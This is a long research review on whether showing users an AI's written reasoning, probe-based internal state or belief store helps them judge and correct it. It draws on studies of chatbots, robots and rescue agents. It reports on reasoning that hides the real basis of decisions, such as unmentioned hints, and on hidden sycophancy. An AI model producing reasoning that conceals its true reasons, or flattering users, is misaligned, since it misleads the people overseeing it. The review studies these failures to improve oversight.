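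Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a misleading hint to the prompt. Suppose the search robot's log contains the remark "another team thinks the storeroom is clear". The robot skips the storeroom, which it would otherwise have entered, but its written reasoning mentions only the camera image. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained to reason step by step mentioned such hints in less than 20% of the cases where they had relied on them. It also cites studies that found these models more faithful than models without such training, though far from perfect.

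Tests that use hints may make written reasoning look less faithful than it is on difficult tasks, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and work showing that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A partner who reads the whole text can't easily tell which parts contributed to the answer.

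Two kinds of intervention can help test whether a model's written reasoning drives its decisions. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts an error into the reasoning and checks whether what follows changes. If it doesn't, the model may not have been relying on that reasoning, or it may have noticed the error and corrected for it. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that changes the factor given as decisive in the reasoning. If a robot writes that it is skipping the storeroom because its battery is low, an engineer can rerun the decision with a full battery. If the robot still skips the room, the low battery wasn't the reason.

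Checking whether the answer is correct cannot replace these tests. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relation between how unfaithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was right. It also found that the less certain a model was of its answer, the less faithful the final step leading to that answer tended to be, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. A partner most needs to know the real reasons for an answer when the model is uncertain of it.

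### Giving the agent a belief store

An engineer can store an agent's beliefs outside the neural network instead of trying to extract them from it. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, gave language models a separate program that stores a probability for each place where an object could be. A model can query the program for the location of an egg, for example, and get a ranked list of places.

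The program follows simple rules. If the egg could be in any of four places, each starts at 25%. When the agent looks in the fridge and finds no egg, the fridge drops to 0% and the other three rise to 33%. When it finds the egg, that place goes to 100%.

Kumar and colleagues tested three language models in three text-based games. All three models did better when they could query the store and use a tool that checked whether an action was possible. The store helped most when a game was hard for the model. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find an egg that was in the garbage can. Without the store, it used up all its moves searching elsewhere, including places where the game never puts eggs. With the store, it looked in the fridge, on the countertop and in the microwave, queried the store again, and then found the egg.

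The store in this example combined what the agent had seen with the game's rules about where objects can be. The researchers had programmed in those rules, which the model didn't have. The rules probably explain part of the store's advantage over a version that only remembered past observations. The researchers present these hand-built stores as a test of whether accurate beliefs help an agent, and leave open how an agent could learn such beliefs in a realistic setting.

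A tablet can display a belief store as easily as an older robot's map. The display will be faithful to the store but may not be faithful to the agent, because the language model determines when to query the store and how to use the result. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which agents with a perfect simulator often failed to use it when it would have helped, or misused its output. The firefighter could see a storeroom marked 60% likely to be occupied while the agent heads for the stairs without having checked that estimate.

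One of their experiments does suggest that the models use the information in the store. In a version of the household game where some hiding places were much more likely than others, models that saw the probabilities found objects sooner than models that saw the same places in random order without them. An engineer could test this more directly by entering a false probability in a simulated search and watching where the robot goes, which is far easier than editing activations. The tablet could also show when the model last looked up each room in the store, so that the firefighter would know which marks had not affected its latest decision.

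Wang and colleagues propose a less formal version of the same idea as a remedy for belief inertia. After each action, the agent writes down what it expected, compares this with what it observed, and updates a short description of the situation, which it reads before its next decision. With this routine, their best small agent completed 79% of tasks in unfamiliar homes, up from 71%. A much larger model that already reasoned before every action improved less, from 48% to 50%. Because the description replaces much of the log, the agent has fewer other sources to act on, which should make the description a more faithful display than a map written only for the partner. But the agent also reads its latest observation and a history of its actions, and it doesn't have to give the description more weight than these.

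## Do users judge a language model better when they see its internal state or its reasoning?

Engineers can test a read-out by editing a network's activations or inserting errors into its reasoning, but users usually have only the model's answer, what they already know, and perhaps a display beside the answer. Researchers have given ordinary users two kinds of display: charts computed from activations, and the model's written reasoning. Both affect how people feel about the model. Whether they help people judge it is less clear, partly because the studies define a correct judgement differently.

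### A chatbot's beliefs about its user

Chatbots adapt their answers to the kind of person they seem to be talking to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built TalkTuner, an interface that shows users what the model infers about them. (This is a different Chen from the one behind the SAT model.) A panel beside the chat shows the user's inferred age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage.

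The percentages come from linear probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from 2023. The researchers had no real chats labelled with users' details, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations with imagined users. To estimate a user's gender, the software adds "I think the gender of this user is" to the chat and applies the probe to the activations at that point. On generated conversations held out of the training, the best probes were right 94% of the time for gender and 98% for age, with the other two attributes in between.

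Real people were harder to classify. In a study with 19 participants, the panel was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns of conversation. All 19 had university degrees and at least 17 were between 18 and 34, so a panel that always showed "adult, female, college-educated" would have done better, being right at least 82% of the time.

Some of the panel's wrong guesses about users still seem to have matched the model's internal state. When one man asked what to wear to a party, the panel identified him as a woman, and the model then suggested dresses. The researchers saw several cases like this.

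They also shifted the model's activations along the direction that a probe reads, for example towards "female" and then towards "male". GPT-4 correctly matched the two replies to the two shifts for 80–93% of questions, depending on the attribute, compared with 50% for guessing. The patterns behind the panel therefore influence the replies, at least when someone changes those patterns.

Each participant planned an outfit, a trip and an exercise programme. They used an ordinary chat window for one task, the panel for another, and the panel with controls for the third. The controls let a user fix an attribute, such as "male", and have the model answer again. Participants were significantly more willing to use the panel with controls than the ordinary chat, although five found it uncomfortable to see what the model inferred about them. They filled in questionnaires only after using these two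 versions, so the ratings can't separate the effect of the display from that of the controls.

Nearly half of the participants found biased answers. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status towards "low", and got an eight-day trip. Three got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Nobody had planted these faults, so this is better evidence of error detection than most studies offer. But the researchers did not measure how many biases people would have found in an ordinary chat, for example by asking the same question as a man and then as a woman.

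Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had guessed who they were. Chen, Wu and colleagues call this calibrating trust, but that is doubtful, because a model can correctly represent its user as a 25-year-old woman and still give her a bad exercise plan, or a worse one than it would give a man. One woman had a much better reason to adjust her trust. She became critical of the chatbot after she set her gender to male and got better answers.

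### Scores for a chatbot's personality

A newer interface displays the chatbot's own traits. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tracked six of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), romanticness, sophistication and roboticness.

For each trait, they had the model answer 40 questions under instructions to show the trait and again under instructions to show its opposite. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers **v** that points from the opposite towards the trait. During a chat, the score for the trait is

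*s* = (**a** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖²

**a** is the list of activations in one layer at the end of the user's message. The dot product **a** · **v** multiplies each number in **a** by the number in the same position in **v** and adds up the results. Dividing the dot product by ‖**v**‖², the sum of the squares of the numbers in **v**, expresses the score in units of **v**. A score of 1 means that the activations extend as far in the trait's direction as **v** does.

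The real lists contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If **v** = (3, 4) and **a** = (2, 1), then

*s* = (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / (3² + 4²) = 10/25 = 0.4

If **a** = (−4, 3), the score is 0, because these activations have no component in the trait's direction. A negative score indicates the opposite trait. The researchers then rescaled each trait's scores to run from −1 to +1.

To validate the scores, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 100 sets of chatbot instructions per trait, ranging from level 1 (for example, as unempathetic as possible) to level 10. A linear fit between the requested level and the score explained at least 90% of the variation for every trait. Three people also rated a sample of the instructions, and their ratings were within about one point of the requested level on average.

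The score therefore tracks what the chatbot is instructed to do. No one rated how empathetic the chatbot's replies were in either check. An instruction to be warm might affect the activations whether or not the reply is warm.

In the main study, 246 people in the United States each had two ten-minute chats, one with an ordinary assistant and one with a chatbot that would play any character. Nobody saw scores during the first chat. During the second, 81 people saw only definitions of the traits, and 85 saw a static chart of the scores that the chatbot's instructions produced before the conversation began. The other 80 saw a chart that updated after every message, with a record of past scores and a notice of the largest change.

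Participants rated each trait from −10 to +10 before and after the chat. Karny and colleagues calculated each person's error as the typical distance between their six ratings and the six activation scores. The table gives differences between groups as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by how widely individuals vary. Negative values mean smaller errors.

| Groups compared | Ratings | Scores used as the reference | *d* |
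|---|---|---|---|
| Either display, no display | Before the chat | At the start | −0.49 |
| Either display, no display | After the chat | Average over the chat | −0.36 |
| Changing display, static display | After the chat | Average over the chat | −0.32 |

All three differences were statistically significant but modest. If errors follow a normal curve, a *d* of −0.36 means that about 64% of the people with a display had a smaller error than the average person without one. The benefit appeared mainly in chats with the role-playing chatbot, whose scores varied more.

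### Is reading the gauge the same as judging the model?

A rating counted as correct if it matched the activation scores, and the displays showed activation scores. Before the chat, people with a display could see the reference scores while they gave their ratings. The researchers accept that this part of the test mainly checked whether people could understand the chart.

They argue that the ratings after the chat are different because participants had to judge the whole conversation. No single reading gave the average, so participants must have combined the readings with what they saw in the chat. Remembering and combining a dozen readings does take some skill, but it is skill at reading the display. For example, if the empathy scores in a short chat are −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, someone who averages them from the chart and answers −0.4 makes no error, even if she never reads a reply.

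One participant's rating shows how much depends on this choice. The participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. The replies seemed "very kind and empathetic", so the participant ignored the display and rated the chatbot's empathy at +1, the maximum. The activation score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so the study counts the rating as a very large error.

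Karny and colleagues say that the replies read as supportive on the surface. If other readers would also have found them kind, the participant judged the chatbot's behaviour correctly and the gauge was measuring something other than that behaviour. The score might still be a useful warning, for example if the chatbot later became cold, but the study did not test that.

Another case gives the score some support. A participant with the static chart saw a slightly positive score for empathy but found the model "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The scores hidden from this participant had turned sharply negative after a question about retirement savings. The text and the activations agreed, and the participant was right to reject the outdated chart. The researchers chose both cases as examples, so the cases don't show which kind is more common.

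The same problem affects the result for people without a display. Ten minutes into the first chat, their ratings had moved further from the scores. For the ordinary assistant, the typical error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on the scale from −1 to +1. The researchers conclude that the chatbot's words don't help people understand its underlying state. But people may have learned how the chatbot behaved, and the score may not measure that behavior well. Independent ratings of the replies would help decide between these explanations.

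For some traits, a reader's impression would also be a poor standard for checking the score. Karny and colleagues point out that a model could favor a user's bias over the facts without the text revealing it. A reader who shares the bias would rate such a reply as honest. A better test of the sycophancy score would have users tell the chatbot something false and predict whether it will agree. Their predictions could then be checked against the chatbot's reply, independently of the gauge.

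The display may also have prevented some overconfidence. People without it rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher at the end than at the start, on a seven-point scale, and their trust rose by 0.27. Neither measure rose among people with a display. But the paper reports a significant rise in one group and no rise in the others, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the groups' changes.

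### Which errors people miss in written reasoning

Written reasoning makes this easier to study, because researchers can plant an error in it and know where it is. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this with moral judgements. They recruited 800 people online and showed each person one picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some left out an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

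The last column of the table gives *d′*, the measure of how well people tell flawed from sound, calculated from the percentages.

| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 1.4 |

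People failed to notice about three-fifths of the missing steps and about a third of the other errors, even though the researchers asked them directly whether there was an error. They would probably miss more in everyday use, when nobody asks.

The museum study with Pepper did not settle whether omissions are harder to notice than false additions. Park and colleagues tested this more directly and found that omissions are harder to notice in written reasoning. However, people often leave out steps they consider obvious, so some participants may have noticed a gap without considering it an error.

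Language models have the same difficulty. When the researchers asked six models to check the flawed reasoning, the models found 30–68% of the missing steps and 70–94% of the contradictions. Telling the checker to look for omissions raised its hit rate to 90%, but it then also objected to half of the sound reasoning chains. Omissions were the most common flaw in reasoning that models had produced without planted errors.

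The wording of the reasoning also affected how often people reported errors. They reported one 50.4% of the time when the reasoning used cautious words such as "might", and 40.5% of the time when it used words such as "definitely" and "clearly", although their agreement and trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, the averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so a confident tone may also have reduced false alarms. In that case, it made people less ready to object, but not necessarily worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

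### Agreement and trust

In the same experiment, agreement with the verdict and trust in the system were closely correlated (0.82). People who noticed a planted error gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, about the same as people who saw sound reasoning.

Park and colleagues write in their summary that users often equate trust with agreement. That is a natural reading of the correlation, but the correlation doesn't show that agreeing with a verdict made people trust the system or stop looking for errors. The researchers say they haven't shown that agreement reduces attention. Participants answered the question about errors first, so finding one might have led them to lower both other ratings. People who generally like AI might also rate everything higher.

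Trusting a system because you agree with it is sometimes reasonable. If you are confident that an action is wrong and the system gives the same verdict, you have some evidence that it judges as you do. But its reasoning may still be bad, and bad reasoning that reached the right verdict this time may reach the wrong one next time. The reasoning behind a welcome answer is therefore also worth checking when a person oversees a model. Park and colleagues suggest using disagreement between a person and a model as a signal to inspect the model's reasoning. That would catch some errors, but it would miss bad reasoning behind answers that people already agree with.

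### The format people prefer and the one they use best

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats for presenting a model's reasoning, with 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge in each format, and the researchers kept only the problems it answered correctly in all six. They then planted a single error in some of the solutions and asked participants to find the faulty step or say there was none.

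One of the formats gave only a direct answer. The table shows the other five.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| The most common answer from five attempts, with its reasoning | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
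| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

More people preferred the format with a plan than any other, but readers found the faulty step in it only 57% of the time. With plain steps, they found it 95.5% of the time and raised the fewest false alarms. A plan may look well organised but make errors harder to find, because the reader has to check both the plan and whether the model followed it.

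The gap between preference and accuracy is plausible, but the study is too small to establish it firmly. Only 13 people preferred plans, while 11 preferred plain steps. Each person judged each format only once for errors, and only some of those solutions were sound. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% therefore probably reflect one or two people raising a false alarm with one format and five with the other. The main results include no significance tests.

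For the general-knowledge questions, the researchers could plant errors cleanly in only two of the formats, the series of smaller questions and the template. People may have found fewer errors in the template partly because its errors were harder to find.

Lim and colleagues also asked which format made errors easiest to locate. The series of smaller questions got the most votes, 13, even though it had the highest rate of false alarms. They present this as a sharp divergence between what people say and what they do, but people located 90.5% of the errors in that format, so the choice wasn't unreasonable. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, rather than locate, 16 people chose plain steps and 9 chose the smaller questions, which agrees with the results.

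The smaller questions seem to have made people object more often, whether or not there was an error. Whether that is useful depends on the consequences of a false alarm. A student checking homework loses a minute, while someone who rejects a correct medical calculation could do harm.

### When users cannot check the answer

In the studies of planted errors, participants could compare each step with a picture or with the problem itself, but people often turn to a language model because they can't check the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) simulated this situation by giving participants no way to verify the solution. Reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer both made participants more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't help them tell the difference. Explanations could affect the commander in the van the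 same way.

Shorter reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. Commercial chatbots often show a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. In the experiments in *Explaining Too Much?*, summaries significantly raised trust but didn't change people's performance compared with showing no reasoning. Showing the full text from an openly available model made performance worse. People greatly overestimated their performance in every condition, including when they saw only an answer, so the reasoning neither caused nor corrected their overconfidence.

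Seeing a model's reasoning may also lead people to neglect what they know themselves. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 752 people acted as hiring managers and screened applicants with a language model's help. They saw none of its reasoning, a brief version or an extensive one. Seeing the reasoning increased their trust, but they made less use of knowledge that only they had. Screening applicants is very different from fighting a fire, but the same effect could lead the firefighter to disregard a voice that the robot has missed.

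In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), participants verified factual claims with a model's rationales beside them. They said they used the rationales mainly to audit the model's output and decide how far to trust it. They wanted the reasoning in steps that adapted to their needs, with some indication of certainty. Sun and colleagues conclude that poorly designed rationales can help people decide but still lead them to trust the model too much or too little.

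The request for signs of certainty is sensible, but the form of those signs matters. The scout robot's confidence figures helped because they were lower when the robot was wrong. A word such as "definitely" in a model's reasoning may reflect only its writing style, and Park and colleagues added such words in their experiment regardless of whether the reasoning was sound.

### Tools that mark suspect steps

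A more practical problem is the length of the reasoning, which can run to more than a hundred steps for a single answer. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that marks steps likely to be wrong and shows which later steps depend on them.

Suppose a model has to calculate how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It writes that the telescope was launched in 1992, when the correct year is 1990, and subtracts 1992 from 2025. The tool ReasonDiag splits this text into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier statements each one depends on. It searches the web for evidence about the launch date. It also translates steps into formulas so that a logic program can check whether each follows from its premises. The subtraction is correct, but ReasonDiag draws a red line from the wrong date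 to the subtraction, so the user can see why the result is wrong.

The researchers tested the tool on 13 chains of reasoning with hand-labelled errors. It found about 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of the steps it marked were wrong. For every ten errors, a user would get about eight correct marks and 18 false ones. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found fewer errors (66%) but also produced fewer false marks, with 43% of its marks correct. The researchers prefer to find more errors and let users dismiss the false marks, because users have to go back to the full text to find an error the tool missed.

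This works only if users examine the marks. Some may start to ignore them after opening several false ones. Others may read only the marked steps and assume the rest are correct, although the tool misses a fifth of the errors. The marks are the beliefs of another fallible program, and users can trust them too much.

Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two problems and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. All of them used the tool, so the ratings don't show that they found more errors than they would have in plain text. The examples are more informative. A mathematics student traced a wrong answer back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed one from the thousands without reducing that digit. On a question about baseball statistics, another participant saw that the model had first written "but I'm not sure" about a figure and later treated it as a fact, without any new evidence.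 The student could check the arithmetic from the problem itself, but checking the baseball figure would have required an outside source, for which the tool offers search results.

### What users can check, and against what

The displays differ mainly in what a user can compare them with.

| Display | The user can compare it with | The comparison does not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the user | Her own age, gender and education | Whether the belief affected a particular answer |
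| Personality scores | The tone of the replies | Which is misleading when score and tone disagree |
| Written reasoning | The question, other steps, outside sources and her own knowledge | Whether the steps produced the answer |
| Reasoning with marked errors | The premises and the evidence the tool has found | Errors the tool has not marked |

TalkTuner has an unusual advantage because users know their own age and gender, so they notice immediately when the model's beliefs about them are wrong. To check whether a false belief affects the answer, they can change the setting and ask again. Users who see written reasoning can try something similar by changing a fact described as decisive in the reasoning and asking again.

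Users who see personality scores have much less evidence to judge by. If the chart shows strong sycophancy and the reply sounds honest, the user can't tell whether the model is flattering her subtly or the score is wrong. She might check the reply's factual claims, but then she is judging the reply by the facts and using the score only to decide where to look. Karny and colleagues warn that a company could lower the displayed level of sycophancy to make its product seem safer. Most users would have no way to notice. They depend on someone with access to the model's activations to verify the scores.

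A patient reader can find contradictions and false claims in a model's written reasoning without special tools, but the steps she checks may not be the ones that led to the answer.

Reasoning can be more useful than internal state to someone who has evidence the model lacks. Suppose a language model controls the search robot. A chart showing "storeroom occupied: 3%" conflicts with the voice the firefighter has heard, but it doesn't show whether the robot has already taken the sound into account. If the robot also writes "the camera shows nobody, so the room is empty", she can see that its reasoning leaves out the sound. This is the kind of omission people miss most often, but she has a better chance of catching it than someone reading about a stranger's moral dilemma, because she has just heard what is missing.

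She still has to act on it, and the hiring experiment gives some reason to think the robot's argument would make her discount the voice. No study here showed people the same false belief as a chart in one condition and as written reasoning in another, while also giving them private evidence against it. That comparison would show whether the extra detail in the reasoning does more to help people notice the error or to persuade them to accept it.

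## How does a representation that both partners can read and correct change their work?

If a firefighter sees that the robot's reasoning leaves out the voice, the robot will still act on that error until she tells it. Seven visitors to the museum noticed a mistake in Pepper's record but told Pepper that the record was correct, so the robot didn't benefit from what they had noticed. If the partner can edit the display as well as read it, she can introduce both her knowledge and her mistakes into the agent's belief state.

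### Common ground

The psychologist Herbert Clark used the term *common ground* for what two people both believe and each know the other believes. The second condition matters in practice. If two firefighters have each found the same staircase blocked, but neither knows that the other has, both will spend time reporting it over the radio.

A display that only one side reads can't meet that condition. The table follows the storeroom through three steps.

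| Step | What the firefighter knows | What the robot represents about her |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet shows a grey room | The robot takes it to be empty | Nothing, not even whether she has looked |
| She hears a voice and taps "occupied" | She has sent a report, which may not have arrived | She thinks someone is inside |
| The tablet marks the room as disputed | The robot has her report | She thinks someone is inside and can see that the robot knows this |

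Their disagreement becomes common ground only at the third step. They don't have to resolve it, because the robot can keep its low probability and still plan around the dispute, for example by leaving the storeroom to her.

Common ground can also be false. If both partners believe the storeroom is empty, and each knows the other believes it, each may treat the other's belief as support, even though the firefighter got hers from the tablet. A shared map helps partners coordinate even when it is wrong.

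### A map in place of video

*Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) describes work at the Idaho National Laboratory, at a time when operators mostly steered remote robots by video. The researchers had noticed that this caused trouble at doorways. The door frame leaves the picture well before the robot reaches it, so the operator thinks the robot is already through. The robot senses the frame and stops, but the operator sees a clear room ahead and keeps pushing the joystick.

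Researchers built a 3-D map to show operators why the robot stopped. The robot drew a flat map from its laser scans, and the software gave the walls height so the operator could view the scene from the robot's position or from above. The robot could add items to the map to show what it had perceived or intended to do, and the operator could add labels, waypoints and still images from the camera.

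In an experiment at a science centre in St. Louis, 64 visitors, most of them high-school students, steered a robot through a maze several storeys below. They had three minutes to map as much of the maze as possible. Everyone had the flat map. Half also had video, and the other half had the 3-D map covering the video window.

| Average per person | Video | 3-D map |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick messages (a measure of workload) | 1,229 | 1,058 |
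| Joystick vibrations (a measure of navigation errors) | 14.3 | 11.0 |
| Feeling of control (1–10) | 7.1 | 7.2 |

The two groups mapped about the same amount of the maze. The 3-D map interface needed only about a fiftieth as much data as the video, which is useful underground, where video links often fail.

The vibrations are the most informative of these measures. The joystick vibrated only when the operator pushed in a direction that the robot had already blocked to avoid a collision, so each vibration marks a disagreement between them about whether the way was clear. The 3-D map reduced these disagreements by 23%. Bruemmer and colleagues take this as progress towards a shared understanding, which is reasonable if the robot was right about the obstacles. But if a faulty laser had put a wall on the map where there was none, operators who believed the map would also have stopped pushing that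 way, and the number of vibrations would still have fallen.

The experiment did not test what editing the robot's map adds to reading it. People had little reason to insert labels during three minutes of exploring, so the improvement probably came from reading the map rather than correcting it.

### Showing what the robot has understood

A person can correct a robot's map only if the robot understands the correction. *Situated Language Understanding with Human-like and Visualization-Based Transparency* (Perlmutter, Kernfeld and Cakmak, 2016) describes a system that interprets spoken commands about objects and surfaces. The system uses Bayesian inference to combine speech recognition, the direction the person points, and what the robot has recognised in the scene.

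Suppose someone points at two cups and says "the cup" to a robot. Based on the pointing, the robot gives the blue cup a 55% probability and the red cup 45%, and the words don't help. If the speaker sees both cups highlighted, she can add "the blue one". Without the highlight, she would have no reason to say more. If the robot is nine times more likely to hear "blue" when she means the blue cup than when she means the red one, the blue cup's probability rises to 92%.

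In a study with 20 people, visualisations of what a robot had understood affected how accurately people understood the robot and how effectively and efficiently they commanded it. Perlmutter and colleagues argue for visualisations because people often misjudge what a robot can see or hear, and most earlier research had tried to make robots understandable through human-like speech and gestures.

A more recent experiment varied how much the two sides exchange. San Martin, Kildal and Lazkano (2025), in *An analysis of the role of different levels of exchange*, had 24 people build a small structure from blocks with a robot arm. The people had the pillars, and the robot had the bridges and triangles. A headset tracked each person's gaze, and the system was set to treat a gaze of 0.6 seconds on a piece as a sign that the person wanted it. If the piece was a bridge or triangle, the robot then pushed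 it closer.

Each participant worked with three versions of the system. In the first, a sound indicated that the system had identified a piece, but not which one. The second added the name and a picture of the piece. In the third, the person also looked at a button for two seconds to accept or reject the choice before the robot moved.

People placed 9.0 pieces on average with the sound alone, 10.9 with the picture and 10.4 with the confirmation. They rated their understanding of the situation at 5.3, 6.7 and 6.3, respectively. In interviews, 17 of the 24 expressed mistrust of the sound-only version, and one person said you had to assume the system was identifying pieces correctly.

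People worked clearly faster with the picture than with the sound alone, but once the system had identified a piece, they took equally long to place it in both versions. This suggests that the picture saved time earlier, while people were still getting the robot to understand what they wanted. Some said they had to adjust their head and eyes to guide the system to the right piece.

Confirmation increased the time between pieces from 11.4 seconds to 16.1. San Martin and colleagues attribute this to the two-second look at the button, but the time from identification to placement grew by only about 1.8 seconds, which leaves almost three seconds unexplained. People may have spent some of that time on choices they rejected, but the researchers don't report how often the system picked the wrong piece or how often people rejected its choice.

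Without those numbers, it is hard to judge whether the button was worth having. If fetching a wrong piece wastes 20 seconds and a confirmation takes two, confirming saves time only when the robot is wrong more than once in ten attempts. Ten participants thought the button unnecessary for this task, but 18 commented in favour of it as a safety measure. In a hazardous workplace, a wrong movement could do far more harm than a 20-second delay.

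The version with the picture already allowed corrections. If it showed the wrong piece, the person could look at another, and the system would update its choice. The third version required the person to agree every time. Letting people object suits mistakes that are easy to undo, while requiring agreement suits movements that could injure someone before she has time to object. Bruemmer and colleagues ended up using both approaches. Their robot originally freed itself whenever it got stuck, which confused operators and led to "a fight for control", so they made it ask permission for that one manoeuvre.

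### Robots that also ask questions

A robot can ask for information instead of waiting for a correction. Lakhmani (2019), in *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested this with 40 people and a simulated military robot. The robot searched a building while the participant watched the street outside and clicked buttons to classify people and vehicles. On some of the six-minute missions the robot only displayed information, while on others it also occasionally asked participants to explain their actions.

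| | Only informs | Also asks |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable (1–5) | 3.14 | 3.33 |
| Intelligent (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.91 |
| Correct classifications (of 28) | 26.9 | 26.5 |
| Targets missed | 0.84 | 1.15 |

These differences were statistically significant but small, and Lakhmani ran enough tests that one or two of the differences could be due to chance. People thought the robot was more intelligent when it asked questions, but the questions had no significant effect on trust, workload or situation awareness. The lack of effect isn't surprising, since the robot asked people about their own reasons, which they already knew.

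In some missions, the robot also displayed its understanding of the participant's goals and reasons alongside its own. This display made no significant difference by itself, but the questions reduced correct classifications only in missions without it. In those missions, participants couldn't see what their answers had changed, which may have made the questions more distracting. However, the interaction was only borderline significant, and the experiment can't show the cause.

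A question about the surroundings would be a better test of error detection. If the search robot asked "Did you hear anyone in the storeroom?", the firefighter could supply evidence that the robot's camera can't. The question would take a moment's attention, as Lakhmani's did, so the robot should ask only when an answer could change its plan.

### An agent that displays its trust in the partner

The robot's belief state may also include beliefs about the partner, such as whether she is good at searching rooms. *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, 2025) tested what happens when an agent reveals these beliefs. In the study, 120 people searched a simulated disaster area for six victims with an agent called RescueBot.

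RescueBot scored the person's competence and willingness at three tasks: searching rooms, clearing obstacles and rescuing victims. The scores started at 0 and could range from −1 to 1. Helpful actions raised them by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, and unhelpful ones lowered them by the same amounts. A false report about a badly injured victim lowered both the competence and willingness scores by 0.4. RescueBot used the scores to decide whether to rely on the person or do a task itself.

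One group saw none of this. A second saw a live bar chart of RescueBot's trust in them, with colours and emoticons. The other four groups also got reasons, either as text or as charts with explanations, shown continuously or in occasional summaries. For example, RescueBot might write that it had found a stone blocking a room the person claimed to have searched, and that it now trusted their searching less.

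The four groups that got reasons trusted RescueBot more than the group without a display (4.09 to 4.24 out of 5, compared with 3.66) and were more satisfied (4.28 to 4.51, compared with 3.79). The bar chart without reasons did not significantly raise either rating. But its ratings also did not differ significantly from those of the versions with reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasons caused the higher ratings. A different student had designed each version, and the versions differed in many other ways.

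The ratings may also reflect participants' pleasure at being praised. RescueBot's trust in participants was high in every group, so few of them experienced an agent's distrust. Most participants were under 25, and the researchers recruited them through personal networks, which may have led them to rate the designs more favorably.

The display also seems to have changed what people did. RescueBot's final score for its partner's competence averaged 0.66 without a display and 0.80 to 0.82 in three of the groups with one, including the group with the bare chart. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest that people may have used the display as a guide to how to behave. The higher scores could reflect better teamwork, or people may simply have learned which actions raise the score, since it is RescueBot's belief and goes up when a person announces where she will search or asks for help. Most of the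 other measures of behaviour did not differ between the groups, which gives some support to the second explanation.

Participants couldn't dispute RescueBot's scores because they could communicate only through set phrases for announcing plans, reporting victims and asking for help. TalkTuner's users, by contrast, could change what the model inferred about them. Being able to dispute a score matters here because RescueBot's rules treat a false report as a lie even if the person made an honest mistake or was testing the agent, as some museum visitors tested Pepper.

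### Showing only what the partner is missing

An agent that tracks what its partner knows could leave that information off the display. This would shorten the messages that overloaded some people in the convoy experiments, but working out what a partner knows is difficult even in a simple game.

Kolb and Feigh (2024), in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, used a computer game in which a person and a robot cook soup together, each seeing only part of the kitchen. Every 30 seconds, the game paused to show the person two multiple-choice questions, such as where the nearest tomato was. The researchers then replayed 30 people's games and used software to predict each person's answers from the robot's estimate of what that person had seen. The predictions scored between 55% and 75% on average, with half a point for near misses. GPT-4 predicted the answers about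 as well as hand-written rules when both used the same model of the person's knowledge.

These scores were almost identical to the scores people got when the researchers marked their answers against the true state of the kitchen, so a robot that assumed its partner knew everything would have predicted her answers about as well. Kolb and Feigh explain that people soon saw most of the changes that mattered, though they didn't always remember them. The hard part was therefore predicting what people would forget or misunderstand, which can't be done from a record of what they had seen.

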